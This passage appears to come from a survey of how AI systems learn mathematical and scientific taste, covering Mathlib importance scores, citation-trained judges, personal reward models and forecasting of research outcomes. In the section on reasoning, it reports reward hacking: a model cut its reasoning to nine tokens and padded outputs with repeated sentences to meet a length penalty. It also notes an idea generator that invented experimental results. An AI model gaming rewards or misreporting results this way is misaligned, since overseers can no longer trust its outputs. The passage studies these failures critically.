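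Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to need a Guide that learns. They suggest training it to give high ratings to conjectures that the prover solved shortly before it solved the target problem.

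## Learning from the results mathematicians single out

The Guide in Bailey and colleagues' experiment followed instructions that people had refined by reading bad conjectures. Another way to put human taste into a score is to fit the score to the results that mathematicians have singled out. Gangloff did this with Mathlib in November 2026 and tested whether the score could pick out important theorems and definitions before anyone had used them.

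### Three records of what mathematicians chose

Contributors to Mathlib leave traces of their judgement as they write. Gangloff turned three of these into labels for theorems:

- Marked: the documentation of the theorem's file lists it as a main result (3,205 theorems).
- Listed: the theorem is on at least one of four lists kept alongside Mathlib. These include Wiedijk's 100 famous theorems and the topics of an undergraduate curriculum.
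- Named: the comment on the theorem calls it by a name, such as "Fermat's little theorem" (1,684 theorems).

The automatic search for names also caught phrases like "key technical lemma", but the findings held for the 1,098 theorems named after a person.

The three labels hardly overlap. For any two of them, only 3% to 10% of the theorems with either label have both. A pattern common to all three is therefore more informative than if they marked the same theorems.

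### Fifteen features and a weighted score

Gangloff used fifteen ex-ante features, meaning features that a program can compute as soon as somebody has proved a result. Some are properties of the statement, including its length, its number of hypotheses, how much it differs from earlier results, and its "surprisal" (how improbable its wording is according to a language model). Others are properties of the proof, including the ratio of its length to the statement's length, and the dependency height, which is the length of the longest chain of results that the theorem depends on.

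Another feature measures how widely a theorem draws on different subfields:

H = −(sum over subfields k of pₖ log₂ pₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of the theorem's dependencies that come from subfield k. A theorem that relies on four results from algebra, two from topology and two from analysis has H = 1.5. If all eight came from algebra, H would be 0.

Gangloff converted each feature to a percentile within the theorem's subfield, so that a theorem in analysis gains nothing if proofs in analysis are generally long. The score is a weighted sum:

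score = w₁ × feature₁ + … + w₁₅ × feature₁₅

chance of being singled out = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + score))

The constant b reflects how rare the label is. Gangloff fitted the weights on four-fifths of the files, tested them on the rest, and rotated the split until every file had been in a test. In a smaller version with five features, each measured in standard deviations, dependency height had a weight of 0.46 and the number of hypotheses had a weight of 0.30. A theorem one standard deviation above average in height, one below average in number of hypotheses, and average in the other three features would score 0.46 − 0.30 = 0.16.

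The table shows the AUROC of several scores for each label.

| Score | Marked | Listed | Named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length divided by statement length | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Later usage | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All ex-ante features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Judge shown only the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Ex-ante features and judge combined | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

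The ratio of proof length to statement length is a reasonable proxy, but the full set of features is much better. Even so, an AUROC of 0.783 means that in a subfield with 10,000 unmarked theorems, a main result would rank below about 2,200 of them on average, so someone reading down the ranking would still have a lot to read.

Difficulty, which the self-play systems reward, was a weak guide to which theorems were labelled. Gangloff had a prover attempt about 8,500 theorems 32 times each. It proved 8.2% of the labelled theorems at least once and 38.1% of random ones, but only 17.5% of unlabelled theorems that came from the same file or subfield and had statements of similar size. Difficulty alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.56, and adding it to the features computed from dependencies raised the AUROC by about 0.01.

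Later usage added almost nothing to the ex-ante features. This may be because a count of uses mostly measures technical convenience. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lean inserts 74.2% of all the library's references automatically. The second most cited item, with 69,580 uses, is the trivial fact that everything equals itself, while the Chinese remainder theorem is not in the top 100.

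### What the judge knows

The features had an unfair advantage in the table, because they describe the proof and the judge was given only the statement. When Gangloff gave the judge the proofs too, for about 24,000 theorems, it roughly tied with the features on marked and named theorems and scored higher on listed ones, 0.820 to 0.775. Combining the two still gave the best results. The judge was Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024, and a current model might do better.

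Gangloff attributes the judge's lead on listed theorems to its knowledge of the canon, the results that people teach, survey and treat as landmarks. A theorem that settles a century-old problem owes part of its standing to that history, which none of the features record. Gangloff doubts that the judge simply remembered famous statements, because its lead was about the same on the undergraduate curriculum as on the lists of landmarks. But undergraduate theorems appear in many textbooks, so this comparison does little to distinguish memory from knowledge of the canon.

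A more convincing test used 1,418 mathematics papers posted after the judge's release. Gangloff had the judge predict which results the authors had stated in their introductions. It reached an AUROC of 0.702, compared with 0.674 on papers from 2010 to 2018, so it can evidently predict what authors considered important without having been trained on their papers.

### Definitions are much harder to predict

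Mathlib's documentation also lists 2,735 of the 43,306 human-written definitions as main definitions. In Lean, a definition has a type, which specifies what kind of thing it defines, and a value, the defining expression. Gangloff computed the same features as before, using the type in place of the statement and the value in place of the proof.

| Score | AUROC for main definitions |
|---|---|
| Ex-ante features | 0.609 |
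| Later usage | 0.677 |
| Ex-ante features and later usage | 0.682 |
| Judge | 0.549 |
| Features and usage, with weights learned from theorems | 0.522 |

The judge and the weights learned from theorems did little better than guessing. For theorems, the ex-ante features had reached at least 0.783.

The definitions of Gowers's prime and hexal numbers have the same length, dependency height and mix of subfields, so these measures cannot tell them apart. Tappenden points out that syntax does not reveal whether the definition of the Legendre symbol is artificial, and Gangloff's figures suggest that this is true of definitions quite generally.

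Usage is a better guide to definitions than to theorems. In the models that included both kinds of feature, usage had a weight of 0.69 for definitions and 0.02 for theorems. The network analysis by Li and colleagues helps explain the difference. Apart from technical items, the most used entries in Mathlib include the real numbers, topological spaces and categories, all of which are definitions. A mathematician may cite an important theorem only occasionally, but every statement about real numbers has to refer to the real numbers.

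The figure for usage needs some care because it doesn't reflect only hindsight. If a file introduces a definition and then proves twenty theorems about it, the definition has twenty uses on its first day. Even with years of usage data, Gangloff's model predicted main definitions less well than it predicted main theorems without usage data.

Contributors may also be less consistent about which definitions they list than about which theorems. They list about 6% of definitions as main ones but only a little over 1% of theorems as main results. Inconsistent labels would lower every number in the table, so they could account for part of the gap between theorems and definitions. They would not explain why usage beats form, since both are tested against the same labels.

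Gangloff also tested directly whether one could predict a definition's later use from its form. For 7,577 definitions that existed on 1 July 2024, the task was to predict which would be in the top 10% by use in the latest version of Mathlib, and which would be in the top 10% by growth in use. After accounting for how often each definition was already used in July 2024, adding the ex-ante features changed the AUROC by −0.002 for use and +0.013 for growth, and neither change was distinguishable from zero.

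Gangloff concludes that a definition's form does not anticipate its use, but the test only checks whether features of form improve a prediction that already includes the use counts from July 2024. If well-formed definitions are used more from the start, those counts already reflect the effect of form, and the features add nothing. A program that has just invented a definition has no such counts. A better test would record each definition on the day it entered the library, before any other file could use it, and track its use from then on.

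For now, Gangloff recommends that an exploring program keep a new definition provisionally, try to state and prove things with it, and judge it by the outcome. AM did something like this when it updated Worth, and EvoLib does it with skills. But one round of exploration can easily produce 100,000 candidates, and giving each a one-minute trial would take 69 days of computing. The program therefore needs a fast filter before the trials, and a filter with an AUROC of 0.609 would rank an average main definition below about 39% of the others.

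### A theorem among its dull variants

The features also work poorly for choosing among near copies of a theorem. A program that finds a good theorem usually finds many such copies and has to decide which version to keep. Dong and Ma's conjecturer chose badly when it weakened a theorem about remainders.

Gangloff had a language model write four types of variant of labelled theorems. For the theorem that the square of an odd number leaves remainder 1 on division by 8, they might be:

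- Specialisation: the same claim, but only for odd numbers above 100
- Weakening: the square leaves remainder 1 on division by 4
- Generalisation: every even power of an odd number leaves remainder 1 on division by 8
- Trivial variant: the square plus 8 leaves remainder 1 on division by 8

After Gangloff removed the variants that Lean rejected or a prover could not prove, there were 1,467 groups, typically with six candidates each. The task was to pick the real theorem in each group. Gangloff fitted new weights for this task on 5,502 pairs from other theorems, each made up of a real theorem and a variant.

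With trivial variants excluded, the features ranked the real theorem first in 62% of groups, compared with 45% for the judge and 26% for a random choice. But nearly all of this success came from measuring how well a language model could predict each statement from the preceding part of the file. Contributors write that part to lead up to the real theorem, which makes the real theorem easier to predict than the variants. A program deciding which theorem to write has no such text.

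Gangloff confirmed the leak by pairing real theorems with ordinary lemmas from the same files. The language model predicted the real theorem better than the lemma in 70% of pairs when it was given the text preceding the theorem for both, but in only 54% when it was given the text preceding each one.

With the trivial variants included, the score ranked the real theorem first in 55% of groups when it used these features and 33% when it didn't. A random choice would do so in 21% of groups. The judge, which never saw the surrounding text, did so in 34%.

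Even the remaining advantage probably has little to do with taste. Gangloff removed the features that count arguments, then refitted the weights with each type of variant left out in turn and tested them on the missing type. The weights ranked the real theorem above a weakening in 55% of pairs, above a generalisation in 56%, and above a specialisation in only 16%, where guessing gives 50%. They had learned how the language model constructs each type of variant.

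The test may slightly underrate generalisations, because it counts the version in Mathlib as the right answer. Library maintainers often replace a lemma with a more general one, so some of the "dull" generalisations could be improvements.

### How much taste is shared

To find out how much the three labels have in common, Gangloff split the weights behind each one into a shared part and a deviation:

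weights for label c = shared weights + deviation for label c

The fitting procedure penalises large deviations, so a deviation grows only when the data require it. Gangloff then measured how much of each label's predictability remains without its deviation:

share = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the label's own weights − 0.5)

For marked theorems, this is (0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) = 91%. It is 99% for listed theorems and 98% for named ones.

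The shared weights favour theorems that have long proofs relative to their statements, rest on a deep chain of results from several subfields, and differ from earlier theorems. The deviations are small but make sense. File authors care more about novelty, lists favour especially deep theorems, and names go to theorems whose statements are long but are nevertheless familiar to a language model.

These percentages describe only the part of each label that the fifteen features can predict. Any preference that the features cannot capture, such as a liking for surprising connections, is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. The percentages therefore do not show that mathematicians agree on 91% to 99% of what matters.

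There was no measurable difference in taste between subfields. Weights fitted on a single subfield predicted its main results slightly worse than weights fitted on all of them, by 0.019 for marked theorems. This comparison may understate how much algebraists and probabilists differ, because a single subfield has fewer examples, which makes its weights noisier, and because percentiles had already removed differences in what counts as a long proof.

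Individual mathematicians differ in which results they state in their introductions. Gangloff studied 500 prolific authors on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, and estimated each author's deviation twice, using a different half of their papers each time. The two estimates had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27, compared with at most 0.05 for two random sets of papers from the author's main field. However, modelling these differences raised the AUROC for an author's other papers by only 0.008.

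### Other libraries and ordinary papers

Gangloff next applied Mathlib's shared weights, without refitting, to two other formal libraries, Metamath's set.mm and HOL Light. Only five of the features were available in all three libraries.

| Theorems to pick out | Mathlib's weights | The library's own weights |
|---|---|---|
| Metamath, 100 famous theorems | 0.769 | 0.778 |
| Metamath, named after a person | 0.672 | 0.654 |
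| Metamath, other names | 0.416 | 0.583 |
| HOL Light, 100 famous theorems | 0.686 | 0.739 |
| HOL Light, named after a person | 0.749 | 0.715 |
| HOL Light, other names | 0.536 | 0.741 |

The weights transfer well to famous theorems and to those named after people. They fail on theorems with other names, which in Metamath are mostly elementary laws such as the commutative law. Mathlib's weights rank these laws below ordinary results because the laws have short, shallow proofs.

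The successes are less independent than they look, because every library uses the same list of 100 famous theorems, which is also part of Mathlib's "listed" label. Sylow's theorems also have the same name everywhere. The transfer shows that these theorems have similar profiles in different formal systems, but it does not show that separate communities chose them independently.

Ordinary papers provide more independent choices, but the features do much worse on them. In 20,144 arXiv papers, Gangloff compared the results that authors stated in their introductions with other results in the same paper. Features of the statement reached an AUROC of 0.529, features of the proof 0.626 and the judge 0.669. This is partly because informal proofs leave most of their dependencies unstated, so the most informative features are missing. The comparison is also harder because authors had already selected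 the other theorems and propositions in their papers.

The scores also weakly predicted which numbered results later papers would cite. The features and the judge together reached 0.601, while the authors' choices (what they put in the introduction and whether they called a result a theorem or a lemma) reached 0.625. Using all of these together added 0.025 to the second figure, so the scores contain some information that the authors' presentation does not.

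### Asking people and models directly

Researchers can also ask people to rate mathematics and see whether language models agree. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 online participants with university-level experience of mathematics to rate competition problems for interest and difficulty from 0 to 100, and gave 12 language models the same task.

The models' average ratings explained between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. The average ratings from half of the participants explained 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models predicted people's ratings about as well as other people's ratings did. These percentages are imprecise because the study used only 18 problems, two of which were controls (one was "What is 28 + 13?").

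The models matched individual people less well. Mishra and colleagues measured how far a model's ratings would have to move, on average, to reproduce the spread of human ratings. The distance was 12.4 points for the closest model and between 15 and 22 for the rest, compared with 9.5 between two halves of the human group. For a pool of four models it was about 9, so several models may represent the variety in people's ratings better than one.

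Interest was also tied much more closely to difficulty for models than for people. For a typical person, difficulty explained 47% of the variation in interest, but for reasoning models it explained 90% or more. A program that used such a model to judge problems might end up collecting hard ones. In a separate survey, 48 contestants at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated the importance of various reasons for finding a problem interesting. Their answers covered the whole scale, while most models gave nearly the same answer every time.

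Mishra and colleagues had three models write problems, removed the invalid ones and asked new participants to rate the rest. Models that had matched people well on human-written problems did no better than the others on these. The highest correlation with human ratings was 0.34, which was not statistically significant. This is the most worrying result for automated discovery, because an exploring program would use its judge almost entirely on machine-written mathematics.

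In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026), an AI agent read the literature around a research mathematics paper and recorded what changed from each theorem to the next, such as a weaker hypothesis or a wider setting. It then proposed a conjecture that continued the pattern. A second agent proposed a conjecture without this method. Three language models judged the two conjectures for each of 30 papers. They preferred the first agent's conjecture in 50 comparisons and the second's in 29, with 11 ties. They found the first agent's conjectures more significant and ambitious but less plausible.

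A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers compared the conjectures for them without knowing which agent had produced each one. The mathematician preferred the guided conjecture for 8 papers and agreed with the models' majority on 9. This is encouraging, but coin flips would match at least 9 of 12 choices about 7% of the time, and the study had only one expert.

### Value or convention

Gangloff's study assumes that people are more likely to single out a result the more interesting they find it. Gangloff lists several ways this assumption can fail. Famous authors attract citations, results are named after whoever was first, and curricula favour theorems that are easy to teach. A useful technical lemma may be cited often although nobody finds it interesting, and a beautiful lemma may go unnoticed inside a long proof.

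Gangloff counters that these distortions affect different labels. Fame influences names and citations, and teaching influences curricula, but neither determines what a contributor lists as a file's main results. A pattern that appears in all three labels is therefore unlikely to come from any one distortion.

The argument is weaker against a convention that all mathematicians share. They usually prove lemmas that build up to a theorem and call that theorem the main result, so it has a high dependency height because its author built the chain to reach it. The weight on height may partly reflect this convention, which a program could imitate by placing any dull statement at the end of a long chain of lemmas.

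Surveys avoid this problem because experts can give their reasons. *Considerations on Approaches and Metrics in Automated Theorem Generation/Finding in Geometry* (2024) describes a planned survey in which experts would name geometry theorems they considered interesting and give at least five adjectives for each. According to Gangloff, a 2026 survey of experts by Quaresma and Graziani identified six dimensions: simplicity and clarity, surprise, conceptual depth, usefulness, aesthetic value, and historical or pedagogical relevance. A program cannot determine a new theorem's usefulness or historical relevance from the theorem and its proof alone.

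But surveys can also introduce conventions of their own. Annotators for *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) chose the more elegant of two proofs. Their instructions equated elegance with clever tricks, symmetry and shortcuts, and counted long calculations against it, so their choices partly reflect that definition.

Neither method can reward something overlooked by the people whose judgments it relies on, and FERMAT's list of textbook results has the same limitation. A score fitted to Lenat's choices would probably have led AM to drop the numbers with unusually many divisors, which Ramanujan had studied.

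## Training models to judge and propose research ideas

Gangloff used mathematicians' past choices only to rank existing results. Other researchers train a language model to predict which research ideas people will value, then use it as the reward model to train a second model that proposes ideas. Most of this work is in computer science and physics, but the largest project also covers mathematics.

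### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, call their method reinforcement learning from community feedback. The feedback consists of citations. They define a paper's potential impact as the number of citations one would expect it to collect with no time limit, and they train a judge to predict which of two papers has more:

1. They took 2.1 million arXiv papers published up to the end of 2024 and paired papers from the same subfield and about the same date.
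2. They kept a pair only if the citation counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the higher count. Counts of 20 and 12 qualify, but 30 and 22 do not.
3. They showed a language model the titles, abstracts and dates of both papers. The model wrote out its reasoning and named the paper it expected to have more citations.
4. The model answered each question eight times. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong answers 0, and training made the better answers more likely.

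The last step subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If six of the eight answers are right, each right answer counts as +0.58 and each wrong one as −1.73. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

According to Tong and colleagues, the first version of the project, from March 2026, used 696,758 pairs. A revision from August uses 720,341, and the results below come from that revision. About 83% of these pairs are from physics and 4.5% from mathematics.

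To test the judge, Tong and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders and counted the pair as correct only if both answers were right. Random guessing would therefore score 25%. The table gives the accuracy of their largest Qwen3 model, which has 30 billion parameters.

| Test pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All fields, up to 2024 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Mathematics, up to 2024 | 79.9% | 89.7% |
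| All fields, 2025 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Mathematics, after training only on computer science | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Physics, after training only on computer science | 64.4% | 70.9% |
| Biology preprints | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Peer-review scores | 76.8% | 88.5% |

GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the first test without special training, so the judge's lead over a strong general model was small. The judge was 81.4% accurate on papers from September to December 2025, which appeared after the release of the model it was trained from. This is good evidence that it did not just remember citation counts.

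The evidence on fields outside the training data is weaker. Training on computer science alone added 3.4 points in mathematics and 6.5 in physics. In the March version, training appeared to raise accuracy on biology preprints from 45.0% to 71.2%. In the August version, the trained judge scored about the same, but the untrained model scored 65.0%, so most of the improvement disappeared.

The peer-review test was fairly easy because it used only the best-rated and worst-rated tenths of each year's submissions to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference. The median gap between paired papers was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. Reviewers spend most of their effort on much closer decisions.

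### Who scored the proposed ideas

Tong and colleagues then trained a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas. It reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025 and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up study. It writes eight ideas for each paper, and a small version of the judge compares all 28 pairs. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so an idea that wins five of its seven gets a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71.

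After training, the larger Thinker's ideas beat those of the same model before training in 81.5% of comparisons overall and 83.0% for papers published after the training period.

Three language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, evaluated these ideas by majority vote. No person scored them, and nobody carried out the proposed studies. The evaluators came from different developers than the judge, so the Thinker cannot have won just by exploiting quirks of that one small model. But Tong and colleagues used the same prompt for them as for the judge in training, asking which paper "has a higher citation count". The result shows that the Thinker learned to write abstracts that language models predict will attract citations.

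Tong and colleagues defend the evaluators by noting that their majority vote was 84.4% accurate on real pairs of papers, but this doesn't show that the evaluators can judge machine-written ideas equally well. Mishra and colleagues found that models that agreed with people about human-written mathematics problems had no such advantage on machine-written ones.

A second experiment compared the Thinker's ideas with ideas from GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The Thinker's average win rate rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after it. The same three models judged the comparisons, so every vote included a model rating its own idea against the Thinker's.

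The citation data also contributed less than one might infer from the headline figure. When Tong and colleagues used the same small model as the judge without training it on citations, the resulting Thinker still won 73.0% of comparisons. Most of the improvement therefore came from optimising for a language model's existing predictions of what gets cited.

Human votes help show how far to trust such evaluators. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 105 computer science researchers make more than 6,000 blind comparisons of machine-written ideas, then tested 14 language models as judges. Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the researchers' votes on overall quality most often, at 72.6%, while most models scored in the low to mid 60s. The models did worst on feasibility, where only three exceeded 60%. Part of the problem is that researchers often disagree. Two researchers who compared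 the same ideas agreed 56.8% of the time, with ties counting as half.

Newer models seem to judge ideas better. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, compared with 0.43 for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. A current model would therefore evaluate the Thinker's ideas better, if it were prompted to judge their quality instead of their citations.

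### What citations reward besides merit

The judge's written reasoning includes several reasons papers get cited that have little to do with the quality of their ideas. The judge correctly chose Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models over a paper on extracting structured information from text, and gave "brand power" as one of its reasons. It also chose a software library for 3D data over a new method for processing such data, because projects that use a library tend to cite it. In another pair, the judge chose a paper with a new benchmark and a new method, but an overview of a popular object-detection model had more citations. Training on such pairs would teach the judge to favour the overview.

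Tong and colleagues tested whether the judge mainly recognises the work of famous researchers or fashionable fields. They compared papers by the same computer scientist from the same quarter and subfield, and separately compared papers on very similar topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 points, so the judge is unlikely to rely mainly on either shortcut. But two papers by one person can still differ in visibility, or in how easily others can adopt the method.

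Citation counts also favour work that people recognise quickly. The definition of potential impact has no time limit, but Tong and colleagues labelled the 2025 papers using citation counts from July 2026, at most 18 months after publication. Some abstractions take much longer to justify. The general theory that justified the Legendre symbol came more than a century after the symbol itself.

These preferences do more harm when a judge trains another model than when it only ranks existing papers, because the second model can learn to produce topics and wording that the judge favors. Tong and colleagues give an example that starts from a paper on financial reasoning. Before training, the model proposed a way to handle incomplete financial data. Afterwards, it proposed continual learning from live market data, and Gemini 3 Pro's reasons for preferring the new idea included its "trending, scalable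 methodologies". The abstracts for both ideas also describe successful experiments that nobody had run, and nothing in the reward discouraged this.

### Learning one researcher's preferences

Citations combine the choices of many people. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead train a separate model for each researcher. They took 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models produce 2,000 ideas, five per request. Two PhD researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2. Three language models (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) also rated every idea, but gave each one seven scores from 0 to 100, which Gu and colleagues added up.

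They then trained one reward model per rater on 320 of the requests and tested it on the other 80. All five started from the same language model, Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows how often each model ranked two ideas in the same order as a given rater, excluding pairs the rater had tied.

| Ratings to predict | Trained on Terra | Trained on Gemini | Trained on Haiku | Trained on PhD 1 | Trained on PhD 2 |
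|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terra | 77.4% | 76.0% | 76.8% | 67.3% | 59.9% |
| Gemini | 83.6% | 91.9% | 91.3% | 71.1% | 60.3% |
| Haiku | 82.7% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| PhD 1 | 67.1% | 60.5% | 54.4% | 76.6% | 74.7% |
| PhD 2 | 62.0% | 53.0% | 45.8% | 74.6% | 80.0% |

Reward models trained on one language model's ratings predicted the other language models' ratings well. The one trained on Gemini's ratings predicted Haiku's almost as well as the one trained on Haiku's. None of the three reward models predicted either person's ratings with more than 67.1% accuracy, and the one trained on Haiku's ratings scored 45.8% on PhD 2, below the 50% expected from guessing. The test had at most 800 pairs, many of which shared an idea, so the true figure could easily be close to 50%, and the result doesn't establish that Haiku and PhD 2 have opposite tastes.

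Differences in taste may not explain the whole pattern. If they did, a model trained on Haiku should predict PhD 1 about as well as a model trained on PhD 1 predicts Haiku, but the figures are 54.4% and 71.7%. The reward models trained on language models received a literature review for each request, while those trained on people did not, and the scoring systems also differed. Gu and colleagues used the same 80 requests to choose which version of each reward model to keep, which favours each model when it predicts its own rater. The two people seem to come from the same lab, so their similar ratings may reflect a shared background.

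Even with these caveats, the table is a reason to be cautious about panels of language models. Three models that agree may share a preference that people do not have, so their majority vote is weaker evidence than three independent opinions.

Gu and colleagues used each reward model to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, to propose ideas for that rater. Before the reward model scores an idea, another model rewrites it in neutral language, so that promotional wording earns nothing. A general quality judge also rates the idea from 0 to 4 on faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence. The reward is:

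reward = taste score − five quality penalties − format penalty − length penalty

Each quality penalty is (4 − rating)/4. For example, an idea with a taste score of 4.6 and ratings of 3, 2, 3, 4 and 3 loses 1.25 points and scores 3.35 if its format and length are acceptable. An idea that presents expected results as established gets a low faithfulness rating. Scientific Thinker lacked this safeguard.

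The quality judge mattered more than the taste score. When Gu and colleagues trained a version for Terra without the quality judge, Terra preferred the full system's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. When they removed the taste score instead, Terra preferred the full system's ideas in 51. The quality judge may have mattered even more for the people, whose ratings covered a range of only 4 points, while the quality penalties could total 5. The quality judge was Qwen3.8-27B, which had the lower correlation with experts in *InsightPro*.

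The two PhD researchers compared ideas from their own models with ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. PhD 1 preferred the personal model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and PhD 2 in 17 of 30. Random choices would produce counts at least this high about 10% and 29% of the time, respectively. GPT-4.1 was also an old model by November 2026. More importantly, neither researcher compared their own model with the other's, so the personal models may have produced better ideas in general rather than ideas suited to each person's taste. Gu and colleagues did make that comparison with the three language models, and each preferred the ideas of the model trained for it.

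### Forecasting which idea will work

Experimental results depend less on opinion. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained models to predict which of two methods would score higher on a benchmark. They took published results from Papers with Code, a site that listed methods' scores on each benchmark. A language model summarised each method, leaving out its name, date and results. This gave 11,488 pairs of methods, mostly about language processing, of which 869 formed the test set.

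A prediction had to be correct in both orders to count, as in Tong and colleagues' tests. Mule and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B and trained some versions to give only the answer and others to reason first. They also tried an independent set of pairs that other researchers had built.

| Model | Main test | Other fields, from 2024 on | Independent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.1% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
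| Trained to give only the answer | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Trained to reason, best version on new fields | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning setting | 61.1% | 46.0% | not tested |

An 8-billion-parameter model easily beat GPT-5 on the main test, but GPT-5 had no training on the task. The two were about equal on a test in other fields. That second test was also harder because it included very close results, which the main test left out.

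Some of the success on the main test probably came from recognising newer methods. Benchmark scores tend to rise over time, and even an undated description can reveal a method's age, for example by mentioning a type of neural network that has gone out of use. Based on the published counts, always choosing the newer method, and choosing arbitrarily but consistently between methods from the same year, would score about 67%. The model trained to give only the answer was right 84.9% of the time when the newer method had won and 69.7% when the older one had. It scored 65.4% on methods from the same year, where age gives no help, which is better than guessing but well below the overall score.

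### Reasoning that shrank to nine tokens

Mule and colleagues also wanted explanations for the predictions. In one run, they used reinforcement learning without first showing the model any examples of good reasoning. The model gained 3 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. It also gained half a point for including the marker that opens its reasoning and lost half a point for omitting it. The label before its answer was scored the same way. The reward, which could be at most 4, did not depend on what the reasoning said.

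After about 23,000 training steps, the outputs became much longer and the rewards fell sharply. The outputs then shrank to nine tokens, containing only the required markers and the answer, and stayed that length. The rewards returned to roughly their earlier level. Mule and colleagues call this "a clear case of 'reward hacking'".

The description only partly fits, because the model could earn most of this reward only by making correct predictions. Eurisko's H59, by contrast, gained Worth by changing the record of who had made a discovery. The best model on the main test also gave only an answer, and Mule and colleagues count that as a success.

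The half point for the opening marker fits the description better, since it was meant to encourage reasoning and the model earned it without reasoning. But the model could already earn that half point when it wrote out its reasoning, so dropping the reasoning did not raise this part of the score. A more likely explanation is that reasoning did not raise the score and could lower it, because outputs were limited to 3,600 tokens and a long one could be cut off before it reached the answer.

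A clearer case of gaming followed when Mule and colleagues added a penalty for outputs shorter than 600 characters. The model began to repeat three or four sentences before giving its answer, meeting the length requirement without producing the explanation that the penalty was meant to encourage.

The model was first trained on 170 examples of reasoning from papers, then with reinforcement learning. This worked better with one training method, which produced a model that kept writing coherent explanations and scored 71.4%. With another method, the explanations became shorter and more superficial, and in some the model called an idea better because it was "more recent", although the descriptions gave no dates. Coherent explanations are easier to check, but this reward doesn't require the model to base its answer on the explanation it gives.

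### What each signal teaches

| Training signal | What a model can learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Which work other researchers will soon notice and use | Favours visible projects, active topics and convenient tools over work whose value appears late |
| One person's ratings | Which ideas that person wants to pursue | Copies the person's blind spots, and a few thousand ratings may be too few to separate taste from chance |
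| Benchmark results | Which method will score higher on a given test | Covers only published methods, rewards guessing a method's age and ignores whether the test matters |

Opinion distorts experimental results less easily than citations or personal ratings, but experimental results cover the smallest part of research taste. Mule and colleagues give their model the research goal, so it never has to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. Citations and personal ratings do contain information about which questions people consider important. Citations are available for millions of papers, while TIGER needed 2,000 ratings from each person.

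Pure mathematics has no close equivalent of a benchmark result, since a proof checker accepts any correct proof, whether the theorem is deep or dull. The nearest is probably reuse. Citations are a rough record of reuse, but they don't distinguish a paper whose definition made a proof possible from one listed as related work.

Training a judge on one signal and testing it on another can show what it has learned. Tong and colleagues trained their judge on citations and tested it on review scores and a measure of online attention, but both of these, like citations, record what people thought of a paper. Testing it on the pairs from Mule and colleagues would show whether a model that predicts citations can also tell which method works better.

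## Testing research judgement against real outcomes

Judges trained on citations or ratings predict what people will think of an idea. A researcher has to choose a problem, a method and the next experiment before anyone knows the result. Several groups tested models on these choices in the second half of 2026, and their results seem to conflict. The best model beat human experts in one test, while agents in another wrote papers that expert reviewers rejected outright. The tests differ in how many of the three choices they leave to the model.

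### Choosing experiments for a given problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results. The model, called the Researcher, receives a machine-learning problem and describes experiments in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher gains nothing from being a good programmer. Each run allows 40 hours of computing on one H100 AI processor, within a total of 120 hours. Time the Researcher spends thinking while the processor is idle does not count towards the 40 hours.

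Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published another task that they had left out of the set. In it, the Researcher gets about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and selects 500 million to train a small language model. The score is how well that model predicts clean text, averaged over the languages. The pool has about 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu, so one of the Researcher's many decisions is how often to repeat the Zulu pages.

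The 24 human experts, at least two per task, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. They then directed the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments. The best of about three human attempts at each task became the expert baseline, which is a demanding standard because each model's result is an average over six runs.

Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as compute saved:

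compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours

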